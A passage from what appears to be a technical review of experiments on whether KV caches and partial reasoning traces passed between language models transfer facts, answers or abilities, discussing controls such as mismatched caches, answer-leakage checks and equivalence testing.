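A pairing effect of zero could mean that the receiver didn't need the cache or that the channel doesn't work. To tell these apart, Cheng, Das and Ramnath built a task that the receiver can't solve alone. The sender reads four made-up facts of the form "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", with new nonsense words for every question. The receiver's prompt gives one signal word and asks which of four names, labeled A to D, keeps it. An extra control, the *no-private-information* arm, sends the cache of a sender that read four facts in the same format, none of them useful for the question. They also ran the task on KVComm and Cache-to-Cache. All three receivers were Qwen3-8B, and the numbers are correct answers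 out of 500 in each of three runs.

| What the receiver got | LatentMAS | KVComm | Cache-to-Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right cache | 500, 500, 500 | 165, 153, 156 | 114, 114, 117 |
| A mismatched cache | 53, 60, 53 | 111, 117, 111 | 104, 111, 126 |
| A cache of irrelevant facts | 126, 122, 117 | 127, 124, 106 | 99, 108, 113 |
| A cache of zeros | 8, 11, 8 | 126, 119, 119 | 29, 26, 35 |
| The facts as text | 500, 500, 500 | 499, 499, 499 | 499, 498, 500 |

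With LatentMAS, the receiver answered every question correctly when the relayed cache held the right facts, and scored about 25%, as expected from guessing among four options, when the facts were irrelevant. The contrast also appeared in two other sizes of Qwen3, in phi-4 and in Mistral-Nemo-12B, and when ordinary sentences replaced the list of facts. In Mistral-Nemo, however, the receiver scored only 84 to 86% with the right cache, compared with nearly 100% when it received the same facts as text.

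The receiver did worse than guessing when given mismatched caches, because it followed them. In about 64% of its replies, it gave the letter that was correct for the *donor* question, the one whose cache it had received. When given irrelevant facts, it gave that letter in 21 to 23% of its replies.

The receiver's agreement with the donor's letter is a clue to what passed. If the receiver had looked up its own signal word among the donor's facts, it would have found nothing and matched the donor's letter about a quarter of the time. In Cheng, Das and Ramnath's notation, the sender computes its cache from both the question and the facts, so the receiver may have answered the donor's question itself or copied an answer the sender had already worked out. Either could also explain the perfect score with the right cache, so that score does not rule out answer transfer. Keeping the cache and asking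 about another of the four signal words would help to separate the two explanations, much like changing x = 4 to x = 7 in the modulo example. A correct reply would then show that the facts had passed, but it would not show a new ability, since the receiver is a copy of the sender and can already look up a word in a list.

LatentMAS has a setting that discards the cache entries for the prompts and relays only the newest latent thoughts. With this setting, accuracy fell to about 3.5% whether the receiver got the right cache or a mismatched one. This fits the idea that the facts traveled in the stored prompts and not in the latent thoughts, but only about 19% of the replies were readable, so accuracy may have fallen just because the setting broke the receiver.

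KVComm transferred some information, since scores were 7.2 to 10.8 points higher with the right cache than with the mismatched one in every run. That is about a tenth of the effect in LatentMAS. Cheng, Das and Ramnath had adapted KVComm to a model its released code didn't support. They ran its layer selection on the same kind of task they tested, which should have favored it. The method sent the cache from 11 of 36 layers.

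In the Cache-to-Cache test, the pairing effect was +2.0, +0.6 and −1.8 points, which gives no sign that any particular fact got through. The zeroed cache did much worse than the others, which shows that the fuser was connected and affecting the receiver. But Fu and colleagues designed the fuser to combine two models' readings of the same text, and this task used it to deliver text the receiver had never seen. The two models were also much larger than the pairs for which Fu and colleagues tabulate gains. The result is a good reason not to use this fuser to pass private facts, but it is weak evidence about where the benchmark gains came from.

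### Questions the receiver can solve alone

LatentMAS is known for its results on ordinary benchmarks, where every agent can read the question. If the gain comes from the sender's latent thoughts about the question, replacing them with thoughts about a different question should lower the score. Cheng, Das and Ramnath tested this on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (school science) and MedQA (medical exams).

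The researchers expected the difference to be small, and a small measured difference is hard to interpret because an ordinary significance test may find nothing simply for lack of data. *Equivalence testing* instead requires evidence that the effect is small. The researchers choose a margin in advance, below which an effect would be too small to matter. They then try to reject both the claim that the true effect is at least as large as the margin and the claim that it is at least that far below zero. If the data reject both at the 5% level, the effect is probably inside the margin. This requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between the two limits, with a stricter standard when there are several tests.

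Cheng, Das and Ramnath set the margin at 2.8 points, the average gain over text that Zou and colleagues report. They used 500 questions for each combination of model and benchmark and ran each test five times, resampling the receiver's output each time. In a follow-up, they also ran the receiver without a cache.

| Accuracy (%) | No cache | Zeros | Mismatched cache | Right cache | Pairing effect (90% interval) |
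|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 92.36 | 92.00 | 89.24 | 90.76 | +1.52 (1.08 to 1.96) |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 95.64 | 95.76 | 88.08 | 88.28 | +0.20 (−1.19 to 1.59) |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.04 | 92.96 | 93.68 | 93.68 | 0.00 (−0.98 to 0.98) |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.64 | 96.24 | 96.96 | 96.60 | −0.36 (−1.08 to 0.36) |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 64.20 | 60.52 | 74.80 | 75.20 | +0.40 (−1.34 to 2.14) |

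All five combinations passed the equivalence test, as did Qwen3-14B on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge. Mistral-Nemo-12B showed no benefit from the right cache either, but its results were too noisy to establish equivalence. Caches of random numbers reduced accuracy to almost zero in every case, so the receivers were certainly using the caches.

On GSM8K, the mismatched cache had the same final answer as the question in only 7 of 500 cases. The receivers still lost little or nothing, so they had not been getting their answers from the caches.

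The margin is more generous than it looks, because Zou and colleagues' 2.8% is an average over nine benchmarks. On the combinations tested here, their gains over text run from −1.6 to +2.3 points, and a pairing effect of 1.52 points would matter on a test where the claimed gain is negative. However, all seven of the Qwen3 intervals would also fit within a margin of 2.3 points. The larger problem is the choice of tests. Unaided receivers already scored 92 to 97% on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, which leaves little room for a good message to improve their scores. Some of the largest gains that Zou and colleagues report are on programming tests (5.1 and 5.4 points). Cheng, Das and Ramnath left out those tests and the harder competition mathematics because they have too few problems for this design.

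MedQA is the only case with a large gain, and it shows how misleading a zeroed cache can be as the only control. Replacing the right cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.68 points, but only 0.40 of those points came from having the right cache rather than another well-formed one. Compared with no cache, any well-formed cache raised the score by 10.60 points, and the zeros lowered it by 3.68. Without these comparisons, the 14.68-point drop would look like strong evidence that the receiver relied on the sender's medical reasoning.

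Part of the 10.60 points came from formatting. When the receiver had no cache, the marking program could not find an answer in 554 of 2,500 replies. When the receiver had the right cache, that number fell to 34. Among the replies the program could read, the receiver was right in 82% without a cache and 76% with the right one. This doesn't show that the cache made the receiver's medical answers worse, because the unreadable replies may well have been to harder questions. But a cache about another patient can apparently elicit a finished answer in the expected form, which counts as elicitation.

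For Qwen3-4B, the receiver scored lower than it did working alone, whichever cache was relayed. Even the right cache lowered its score by 1.60 points on GSM8K and 7.36 points on ARC-Challenge.

### The four messages

Zhang and Emu had audited LatentMAS a month earlier with a similar design. They compare four settings: no message, a mismatched message of about the same length, the right message, and a *self-generated message*, which the receiver produces for itself about the current question through the same interface and with the same amount of computation. Writing U for accuracy in each setting, they split the total effect of the relay into two parts:

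U(right) − U(none) = [U(mismatched) − U(none)] + [U(right) − U(mismatched)].

The first bracket is the part that remains when the message is mismatched, and the second is the pairing effect. The equation is exact because U(mismatched) cancels, so it holds whether or not each bracket corresponds to a single process inside the model.

| | Problems | Total effect | Kept by a mismatched message | Pairing effect |
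|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

MATH-500 is the most interesting test here because its competition problems are hard enough to leave room for a message to help, but it also has the least data. Zhang and Emu ran each problem once per setting, averaging the results for four mismatched messages. The 15-point gain is equivalent to nine problems out of 60, and the 6.67 points attributed to question-specific content are equivalent to four. The 95% interval for the latter runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points, so question-specific content could account for almost none of the gain or for most of it.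 For the 8B model, the interval includes zero.

Both audits tested Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, so their results can be compared directly. Zhang and Emu found that a mismatched cache lowered the score by 6.17 points relative to no message, and that the right content recovered 5.17 of those points. In Cheng, Das and Ramnath's data, the mismatched cache lowered the score by 3.12 points and the right content recovered 1.52. In both audits the receiver used content specific to the question but would have done slightly better with no message, so a positive pairing effect does not show that the message helped.

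Replacing the sender's message with one the receiver generates itself tests whether a second agent was needed. The agents in LatentMAS share the same weights, so the sender differs from the receiver only in its instructions and in what it has already computed. On GSM8K, the 4B model scored 2 points higher with the receiver's own message than with the sender's, but the interval includes zero. On MATH-500, the sender's message did better, by 6.67 points for the 4B model (the interval again includes zero) and by 10.00 points for the 8B model (interval 2.50 to 20.00).

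The right message also beat no message by exactly 10.00 points. Together with the last figure, this implies that the 8B model's own message about the problem added nothing, while a message about a different problem added 8 points. It is hard to think of a mechanism that would do this. Ten points is four problems out of 40, so chance seems the more likely explanation.

Fu and colleagues ran essentially the same control on Cache-to-Cache, with results that are easier to interpret. They trained a fuser with Qwen3-0.6B as both sender and receiver, so the second cache contained nothing the receiver didn't already have. Average accuracy was 46.41%, compared with 36.95% for the receiver alone, 41.52% for the receiver fine-tuned without a sender, and 47.95% with a different model as sender. Fu and colleagues conclude that a different sender adds a complementary understanding of the text, and it did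 outperform the receiver's own cache on all four tests, by 0.75 to 2.00 points. But 9.46 of the 11.00 points gained over the receiver alone came from training a large extra module and giving the receiver a second pass over its own cache.

### What a mismatched message leaves in place

A mismatched message lacks the answer to the current question but keeps anything useful for every question of the same kind, so the pairing effect is a poor measure of capability transfer. In the modulo example, suppose all eleven questions use the rule 3x + 2 modulo 11 and the receiver alone gets only x = 5 right.

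If each message contains only an answer, the receiver scores 11 out of 11 with the right messages and 0 with mismatched ones, because no two inputs share an answer. The pairing effect is then as large as possible. If each message contains the rule instead, a message made for x = 4 works just as well at x = 7, so the receiver scores 11 with both the right messages and mismatched ones. The pairing effect is zero, although this is the case in which the receiver learned something it can reuse. A pairing effect of zero therefore shows that the receiver gained nothing from question-specific content, but it is not evidence against capability transfer.

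A positive effect can also have several explanations. The 6.67-point effect on MATH-500 could come from final answers, half-finished calculations, a useful restatement of the problem, or a sound plan that the receiver carried out. Replacing the right message with a mismatched one changes all of these at once, so the comparison can't separate them.

If a message did pass on an ability, the resulting gain would remain when the message was mismatched, mixed with any gain from elicitation, extra computation or a helpful disturbance. In LatentMAS, the message cannot be passing on a new ability, because the sender and receiver are the same model. Nobody has established which of the other explanations accounts for the 8.33 points on MATH-500.

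An experiment by Fu and colleagues shows that a cache can hold something general. They let a model read several solved examples followed by a question, then deleted the cache entries for the examples. This left only the entries for the question, as many as if the model had never seen the examples. Accuracy was 62.34%, compared with 58.42% without examples and 63.39% with the examples left in. The examples had changed how the model encoded the question, and the change remained after they were deleted. The gain of nearly 4 points can't come from the examples revealing the answer, since they were about other questions. It probably comes from elicitation, because the model's weights never changed.

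The pairing effect can also exceed the benefit of the message. When Gazzaev and colleagues split science facts between two diffusion models, the pairing effect was 34.0 points, but the right message improved scores by only 8.2 points over no message. Most of the pairing effect came from wrong messages lowering scores. A receiver that follows its messages will show a large pairing effect even if it would do nearly as well without them.

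### Receivers that have not seen the input

Cheng, Das and Ramnath's audit suggests that a cache matters when it holds something the receiver lacks, but its two halves used different tasks. When the private facts were also in the receiver's own prompt, the receiver scored 500 out of 500 each time: with the right cache, with irrelevant facts and with a mismatched cache. That fits the explanation, but a small benefit from the cache could not have shown up because every score was at the maximum.

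Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, tested a receiver with and without the question in its own prompt, on the same benchmarks. They used two copies of Qwen3-4B, whose cache has 288 groups of keys and values spread over the layers. They ranked the groups by how much accuracy seemed to depend on them, kept the highest-ranked and set the rest to zero. With the question, the receiver did almost as well with 10 groups as with all 288: 88.3% against 91.7% on GSM8K, 87.3% against 88.0% on ARC-Challenge, and 69.9% against 69.8% on algebra problems. Without the question, its accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups and recovered only with more.

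The scores with 10 groups are weak evidence about those groups, since a receiver that can read the question may need none of them, and 10 groups chosen at random did about as well. The condition in which the receiver could not read the question is more informative. The sender had read the question but written nothing, so the receiver mostly needed the question itself, which it then solved with its own skills. This is a transfer of input, and it requires a large part of the cache.

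Chen and colleagues' result may also explain why KVComm did so badly with private facts. KVComm sent 11 of 36 layers, or 31% of the cache, and in Chen and colleagues' experiment a receiver without the input still failed with 52%. This is only a guess, because the tasks and selection methods differ. Sending fewer tokens instead of fewer layers seems to work better when the selection depends on what the receiver needs. In *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026), three senders had different Wikipedia pages, and the receiver's question determined which positions they sent. With Qwen3-8B and a quarter of the positions, accuracy on 50 questions was 55.3%, against 40.7% when the senders wrote text reports. The receiver couldn't see the pages, so the messages must have supplied much of the evidence, but the receiver still had to combine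 it into an answer.

### Whose information is it?

A relayed cache carries the sender's instructions as well as its facts, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether the receiver keeps them separate from its own. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) gave two copies of a model different private cards for choosing a delivery service. For example, one copy was told to prioritize speed and the other reliability. Only the sender's card mentioned a surcharge on Thursdays. Xu then let the receiver read the sender's cache and asked it about the priorities and the surcharge.

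The receiver gave the right surcharge in every answer, so the cache had passed on that fact. But when asked which priority it had been assigned at the start, the receiver named the sender's priority in 49.3% of answers with Qwen3-4B and 49.1% with Llama-3.1-8B. It never did so without the cache. The sender's card stated whose priority it was, and rewriting the card in the third person made little difference. When the sender wrote a signed text message instead, the receiver never made this mistake.

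In these trials the two caches occupied the same token positions. LatentMAS and KVComm instead place the sender's cache in front of the receiver's. When Xu did the same, the error fell to 5.0% in Qwen but only to 43.4% in Llama. Even in Qwen, the receiver did not reliably match each priority to the right agent. When asked for the *sender's* priority, it answered correctly 12.8% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the caches shared positions.

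Xu tested only his own link between two models, not the published systems. But in LatentMAS, the cache that reaches the solver includes the planner's prompt, so some of the effect that remains with a mismatched cache could come from the solver following the planner's instructions. Asking the solver whether it did so would not settle the question. When Xu gave the sender's cache double weight, Qwen reported in 96.1% of answers that another participant's memory had been inserted into its own, and it reported the same in 93.9% when he replaced that cache with a copy of the receiver's own.

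## Reasoning text handed to another model

Written reasoning is easier to check than a hidden state or a cache, because anyone can search it for the answer. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. An engineer can paste this text, called a *trace* or chain of thought, into another model's context. But a finished trace usually contains the answer, so a receiver that succeeds after reading all of it may only have copied the answer. Cheng and colleagues (a different group from Cheng, Das and Ramnath) therefore cut traces off at different points and checked whether receivers succeeded before or after the answer appeared.

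### Prefixes and two ways of answering

The experiments paired each of three senders with each of four weaker receivers, for twelve pairs in total. The problems came from AIME, MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and MMLU-Pro questions have ten options. In a ZebraLogic puzzle, the model must work out who lives in which house and what each person owns, and its reply counts only if every cell of the resulting table is right.

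| Accuracy alone (%) | Role | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Sender | 84 | 81 | 96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Sender | 77 | 83 | 80 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sender | 70 | 76 | 90 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Receiver | 46 | 63 | 62 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Receiver | 40 | 63 | 10 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Receiver | 37 | 62 | 25 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Receiver | 16 | 41 | 8 |

The sender writes one full trace for each problem. A program splits the trace into ten pieces of roughly equal length, breaking between sentences where possible, and builds ten prefixes from them. The first prefix contains the first piece, the second contains the first two, and so on. The receiver gets the problem and one prefix. In *forced answering*, the program closes the reasoning and adds a cue such as "Based on the reasoning so far, the final answer is", so the receiver has to answer immediately. In *continued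 reasoning*, the program leaves the reasoning open, and the receiver can add to it before getting the cue. Each condition is run five times, and the most common answer is taken as the result.

Plotting accuracy against the length of the prefix gives a *prefix curve*. At the end of the curve, receivers have the complete trace and come very close to the sender's accuracy. The average gap is 0.17 points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. One of these receivers solves only 14 of the 90 AIME problems alone. Copying would produce this result, while such a large gain in mathematical ability would be very surprising.

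### Answer leakage

Cheng and colleagues define the point of answer leakage as the earliest prefix in which the trace explicitly states the correct final answer. On AIME, a program searches the trace for the correct answer as a standalone number. This can place the leak too early, since a number like 25 may appear as an intermediate quantity long before the conclusion. On the other two tests, a DeepSeek model checks the trace for the complete answer in one continuous statement. It is instructed not to solve the problem or piece together an answer from separate steps. Cheng and colleagues checked 50 of its judgments on each test by hand and agreed with all of them.

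On AIME, 94.5% of first correct forced answers came at or after leakage. The four receivers' prefix curves also nearly coincided, although one receiver is about three times as accurate as another when working alone. If strong and weak receivers do equally well with the same text, the text must be supplying nearly everything. This is a clear case of answer transfer, even if the early false matches inflate the 94.5% a little.

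When receivers could keep reasoning, the pattern reversed, and 88.1% of first correct answers came before leakage. In one example, the sender first stated the answer in the seventh prefix. Forced receivers answered correctly only at that prefix or later, while several receivers that could keep reasoning got the answer earlier, at different points. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a partial trace can serve as scaffolding for the receiver's own reasoning. False matches can't explain this result, because they would make successes look later relative to the leak.

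### Answers that arrive in pieces

The leakage check works less well on the other tests. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of forced successes came before leakage, but the receivers' own knowledge explains much of this, as noted earlier, and some may be luck. A receiver guessing at random has a one in ten chance of being right, and it guesses again at each prefix.

ZebraLogic has a different problem, because a trace can give away the whole answer without counting as a leak. The answer to a puzzle with five houses and four attributes has 20 cells, and a trace that states 19 of them does not count as leaking it. Yet as few as 16 cells can be enough. If the trace gives four of the five entries for each attribute, the receiver can fill in the fifth by elimination without using any clues.

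About 40% of first correct forced answers on ZebraLogic came before the complete answer appeared, so Cheng and colleagues also counted how many of the solution's cells the trace had stated. On average, it had stated 82.8% of them by the first correct forced answer, compared with 37.7% by the first correct answer when the receiver could continue reasoning.

Both averages combine different kinds of cases. The 82.8% includes receivers that succeeded only after the full answer had appeared. If those receivers had seen every cell, the earlier successes came after an average of about 57% of the cells, too few to solve most puzzles by elimination alone. The 37.7% probably includes puzzles that needed no help, since Qwen3-1.7B solves 62% of the puzzles by itself.

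### Does early success show scaffolding?

The same objection applies to AIME. A receiver that can solve a problem alone will also solve it after a short prefix, so its success will come before leakage whether or not the prefix helped. The four receivers solve about a third of the AIME problems unaided, and the 88.1% figure does not exclude those problems.

In a follow-up analysis, Cheng and colleagues counted 494 cases in which the receiver failed without a prefix but succeeded with one that did not yet contain the answer. Judging by the receivers' own scores, they failed alone on about 700 combinations of sender, receiver and problem, so they reached the answer before the text stated it in roughly 70% of those combinations.

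But a receiver that fails once may still be able to solve the problem, and each new prefix gives it another try. Suppose its most common answer is right one time in ten, whatever the prefix contains. If the answer leaks in the seventh prefix, the receiver has six tries before that, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. That success counts even if the receiver is wrong again at the next prefix. Forced receivers get no such advantage, because a blind guess among 1,000 numbers is almost never right. The difference between the two modes is therefore partly due to luck. Running the receiver equally often with no prefix would show how much.

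Dalton (2026) uses a stricter measure in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, counting a receiver as committed to the right answer only from the point after which it never gives a wrong one. In experiments with forced answers to addition problems, at most 18.8% of cases in any group had reached that point by halfway through the trace.

Cheng and colleagues found some evidence of the same instability. When they stopped the sender as soon as four forced receivers agreed on an AIME answer, accuracy ended 11.93 points below the sender's. When they waited until the same answer came up at two prefixes in a row, it ended 1.51 points above. With continued reasoning, accuracy under the stricter rule fell only 0.74 points, using 74% of the sender's text. Accuracy at a fixed prefix length doesn't depend on repeated chances either, and it generally rose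 as the prefix grew. These results support a real effect of partial traces better than the 88.1% does.

A real effect can still be close to answer transfer. Many AIME problems ask for m + n, where m/n is a fraction in lowest terms. Once the trace contains 7/18, the receiver only has to add two numbers, as with passing 12 in the modulo example, but the program detects no leak until 25 appears. Forced answering gives a partial check, because most receivers can add 7 and 18 without writing anything down. If such near-answers were common, many forced receivers would have succeeded before leakage. Only 5.5% of first successes came then, so more than one small step must usually have remained.

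Cheng and colleagues had a model sort the 494 cases by what the useful prefixes contained. It labeled 235 as giving mainly an approach, 234 as giving concrete intermediate results, and 25 as mixed or unclear. The researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked, so the even split is only approximate.

One prefix with intermediate results came from a problem about three non-negative whole numbers that add up to 300. The prefix contained a good part of the solution, reducing the other condition to 100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000. The receiver still had to derive that (100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) equals zero, so one of the numbers must be 100, and then count the possibilities to get the answer, 601, which it could not copy from the prefix.

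One prefix contained an approach to a game in which players take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens. The approach was to work up from small cases, counting a position as losing if both positions reachable from it are winning. A receiver that follows this will find that the losing positions are those that leave a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. The method works for any number of tokens, so the message could help with questions that the sender never answered. This is the closest these experiments come to capability transfer, but it may equally be elicitation, since a model trained on competition mathematics has probably seen such games before. Keeping the prefix and changing the allowed moves to 1 and 3 would show whether the receiver can use the method or only continue this particular solution.

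### Problems beyond the receiver's reach

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, had each receiver try every problem eight times and kept the problems it solved at most once. They then gave the receiver the first 20, 40, 60 or 80% of a stronger model's reasoning trace, such as one from DeepSeek-R1, and let it continue.

On the mathematics problems that were hard for all ten receivers, none solved more than 9.2% with traces. That is hardly an improvement, because the set could include problems that a receiver solved one time in eight without help. When each receiver had its own set of hard problems, the rates ranged from 19.7 to 35.0%. Receivers did no better with traces from the model that had produced their training data.

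Two of the receivers, Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, also appear in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. In Li and Goyal's experiment, they solved 29.9% and 35.0% of their own hard problems, well below the roughly 70% estimated above. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Li and Goyal average over attempts and prefix lengths, while the 70% counts any success at any prefix before the leak. Li and Goyal's problems are also harder. Even so, the comparison suggests that partial traces help mostly with problems the receiver can sometimes solve, as one would expect from elicitation.

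On programming tests, the same method gave much better results, up to 47.3% on problems that were hard for all the tested receivers. But Li and Goyal found that most of the guiding traces already contained the answers. Without that check, one might have concluded that models can follow each other's reasoning about code but not about mathematics.

### Partial traces that do harm

Part of a trace can also stop a receiver from giving a correct answer that it can produce without the trace. Dalton used two checkpoints (saved copies) of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one from early in training and the final one. Each wrote out its reasoning for the same 100 additions, then received both sets of traces. The table gives the receivers' accuracy with no reasoning, with two thirds of a trace followed by a forced answer, and with all the reasoning up to the sender's final answer.

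| Receiver | Trace written by | No trace (%) | Two thirds (%) | Complete (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | 99 | 19 | 89 |
| Early | Final | 99 | 22 | 96 |
| Final | Early | 98 | 20 | 91 |
| Final | Final | 98 | 17 | 95 |

Both receivers could answer nearly all the sums correctly when they answered immediately, but they got only about a fifth right when given two thirds of a trace. In a larger set of traces, accuracy fell soon after the reasoning began and recovered near the end. Dalton suggests that an unfinished calculation pushes the model towards partial results, such as the sum of a single column. The text makes another output more likely, though the model may still be able to produce the right answer.

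This means a low forced score in the middle of a prefix curve doesn't show that the receiver lacks the information. It also weakens the check for near-answers on AIME, because a receiver that could have added 7 and 18 might still have printed 18 when the program interrupted it. AIME receivers can seldom answer without reasoning, so their scores have less room to fall than those of Dalton's receivers, but this may still cause some of the forced failures.

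Receivers given complete traces did better with the final checkpoint's reasoning than with the early checkpoint's. The early receiver's accuracy rose from 89% to 96%, and the final receiver's rose by four points. The final checkpoint's traces also ended in the right answer more often, on 97 of the 100 problems compared with 90. Passing on more correct answers is enough to explain both gains, even if the final checkpoint's reasoning was no better at teaching.

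*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tested interference from text about a different problem, the written equivalent of a mismatched cache. The test used problems that 15 models had each solved in eight out of eight attempts. It inserted the beginning of the model's own reasoning about another question, then let the model continue. On average, the models still solved 74.9% of the mathematics problems, and the rate had little to do with general ability. Qwen3-1.7B recovered in 98.4% of cases, while AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the models on the ordinary benchmarks, recovered in 33.4%. As with caches, comparing the right trace only with mismatched ones would therefore overstate how much the right trace helps AM-Thinking-32B. The paper avoids this by using a run with nothing inserted as its baseline.

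### Traces that end in a wrong answer

When a reasoning trace ends in the right answer, the receiving model can give the same reply whether it reads the trace or ignores it. A trace that ends in a wrong answer distinguishes the two cases, provided the receiver solves the problem correctly by itself.

Dalton found ten addition problems that both receivers answered correctly without any reasoning but on which the early checkpoint's trace ended in a wrong sum. After reading the trace, the early receiver repeated the wrong sum on all ten, while the final receiver repeated it on seven and gave the right sum on three. So the trace usually overrode an answer that the receiver could produce unaided. The sample is very small, and both receivers are related to the model that wrote the traces. The early receiver was reading its own mistakes, which it may be especially likely to repeat, and the final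 receiver is a later version of the same model.

The repeated errors show that the receiver uses the trace, but not how. In the modulo example, a trace might contain the mistake 3 × 4 = 13, then add 2 to get 15, and conclude that the remainder is 4. A receiver would output 4 whether it copied the conclusion or worked out the remainder of 15 itself. Changing only the conclusion to 9 would distinguish the two cases, because a receiver that copied the conclusion would output 9, while one that worked from the steps would still output 4.

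In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) measure whether one model's reasoning leads other models to the same answer, right or wrong. This differs from measuring whether an explanation lets a reader predict the first model's answers to new questions. They used five models and 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, each of which asks for a clinical value based on a patient's notes. Sharing a reasoning trace raised the agreement rate between two models from 25% to as much as 66%.

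At least a third of the 66% agreement must have been on wrong answers, because average accuracy with shared reasoning was about 40% at best. GPT-OSS-20B scored 45% with its reasoning left empty, but 24% after reading a trace by a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model. When Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model on these calculations, agreement among the models that read its traces rose from 11% to 39%, but their average accuracy stayed at about 30%. Agreement shows that a trace influences the models that read it, but it doesn't test whether they gain an ability.

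To guard against copying, Pal and colleagues had a separate model delete every sentence that directly stated the final answer, leaving the rest of the trace unchanged, before they passed it on. They also report accuracy with the full trace. The 1.5B model scored 10% with empty reasoning, 39% with a full trace from GPT-OSS-20B, and 26% with the answer sentences removed, so nearly half of its gain depended on those sentences. OpenThinker-7B rose from 18% to 40% with the full trace and to 44% without the answer sentences. With 100 questions, the four-point difference is probably noise, but the deletion clearly didn't remove this model's gain.

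The remaining gains could come from a usable method, or from intermediate results that the deletion leaves in place, which can be enough to determine the answer on this test. A trace may contain the right formula with the patient's age, weight and blood values already filled in. Once the sentence with the result is removed, the receiver only has to do the arithmetic, which a 7B model often can. For a new patient, the receiver would need to choose the formula and find the values itself.

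### Can a trace carry an editing style?

Models that repair programs often rewrite lines that were fine. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with a reward for passing the tests and for changing only what the repair requires. They measure the latter by *edit precision*, the share of changed lines that were needed to fix the bug. They then gave the trained model's reasoning about a buggy program to other models, which wrote the repair. The reasoning is meant to convey the habit of making only necessary changes, as well as a solution.

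The untrained version of the same 9B model raised its pass rate from 41.2% to 58.3% and its precision from 43.9% to 58.4%, and its average edit shrank from 13.7 lines to 6.5. Five larger models gained between 4.6 and 12.4 points of precision, while their pass rates changed by −1.5 to +4.3 points. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the tests on 87.3% of tasks after reading the trace, compared with 64.6% for the 9B model that wrote it, so the larger model can't have been copying all of the smaller one's repairs.

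Zhan and colleagues describe this as teaching stronger models to edit precisely. But the test programs contain single-line bugs, so a trace that names the broken line contains most of the solution. The trained 9B model's reasoning quoted every buggy line word for word in 71% of tasks, and in 46% it also quoted the corrected line. A receiver given the corrected line is unlikely to change anything else, so its edit will look precise whatever its usual editing style.

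Comparing several donors (Zhan and colleagues' word for senders) helps separate the two explanations. The donors are all 9B models, and the receiver is always Qwen3.6-27B.

| Training of the donor | Donor's own precision (%) | Quotes every buggy line (%) | Quotes the corrected line (%) | Change in receiver's pass rate | Change in receiver's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 43 | 27 | −7.4 | +2.6 |
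| Reward for passing tests only | 41.7 | 78 | 54 | +0.4 | +7.4 |
| PreciseCoder | 67.9 | 71 | 46 | +4.3 | +11.1 |

The donor trained only to pass tests is the most informative. Its own edits are slightly less precise than the untrained model's, so it has no careful style to pass on. Yet its traces raised the receiver's precision by 7.4 points, two thirds of the gain from PreciseCoder's traces. They contained the buggy line and the corrected line more often than any other donor's traces in the table. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from information about where the bug is and how to fix it.

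That leaves 3.7 points for PreciseCoder, or 2.7 using the average of its three training runs. Quoting can't explain this remainder, because PreciseCoder quoted both kinds of line less often. The receiver may be picking up a style of reasoning. Zhan and colleagues found that PreciseCoder more often considers in its reasoning whether a line is worth keeping. Or PreciseCoder's diagnoses may be more accurate, since a donor can quote the right line and still misjudge what is wrong with it. A donor trained with a simple penalty on edit size also gave a gain of 11.1 points, so whatever the receiver picks up is not specific to PreciseCoder's reward.

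These comparisons change the donor but keep the program the same. If the receiver has picked up a style, the effect should also appear on a different program. To test this, one could give the receiver PreciseCoder's reasoning about a bug in one program and ask it to repair a bug in another. The control would be the tests-only donor's reasoning about the first bug. If the receiver's edits became smaller only after PreciseCoder's reasoning, the effect could not come from being given the location of the bug or the corrected line.

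## Moving an operation from one prompt to another

Patching allows a similar test inside a single model, keeping the hidden state the same while changing the problem. *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer* (Quirke, 2026) applied this test to attention heads that seem to hold an operation such as addition. (The clock-time head mentioned earlier comes from this study, which has appeared under two titles.) If a head's output carries addition, copying it from a prompt that asks for a sum into one that asks for a difference should make the model add. That would be elicitation at most, since both runs use the same weights, but it would show that the output specifies an operation and not just one result.

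### Necessity, readability, repair and transfer

Quirke separates four claims that researchers often merge:

- *Necessity*: removing the head damages performance on one kind of problem more than on others.
- *Readability*: a simple classifier can tell from the head's output what the prompt asks for.
- *Repair*: after the removal, putting the head's original output back undoes the damage.
- *Transfer*: copying the output into a different prompt makes the model carry out the source prompt's operation there.

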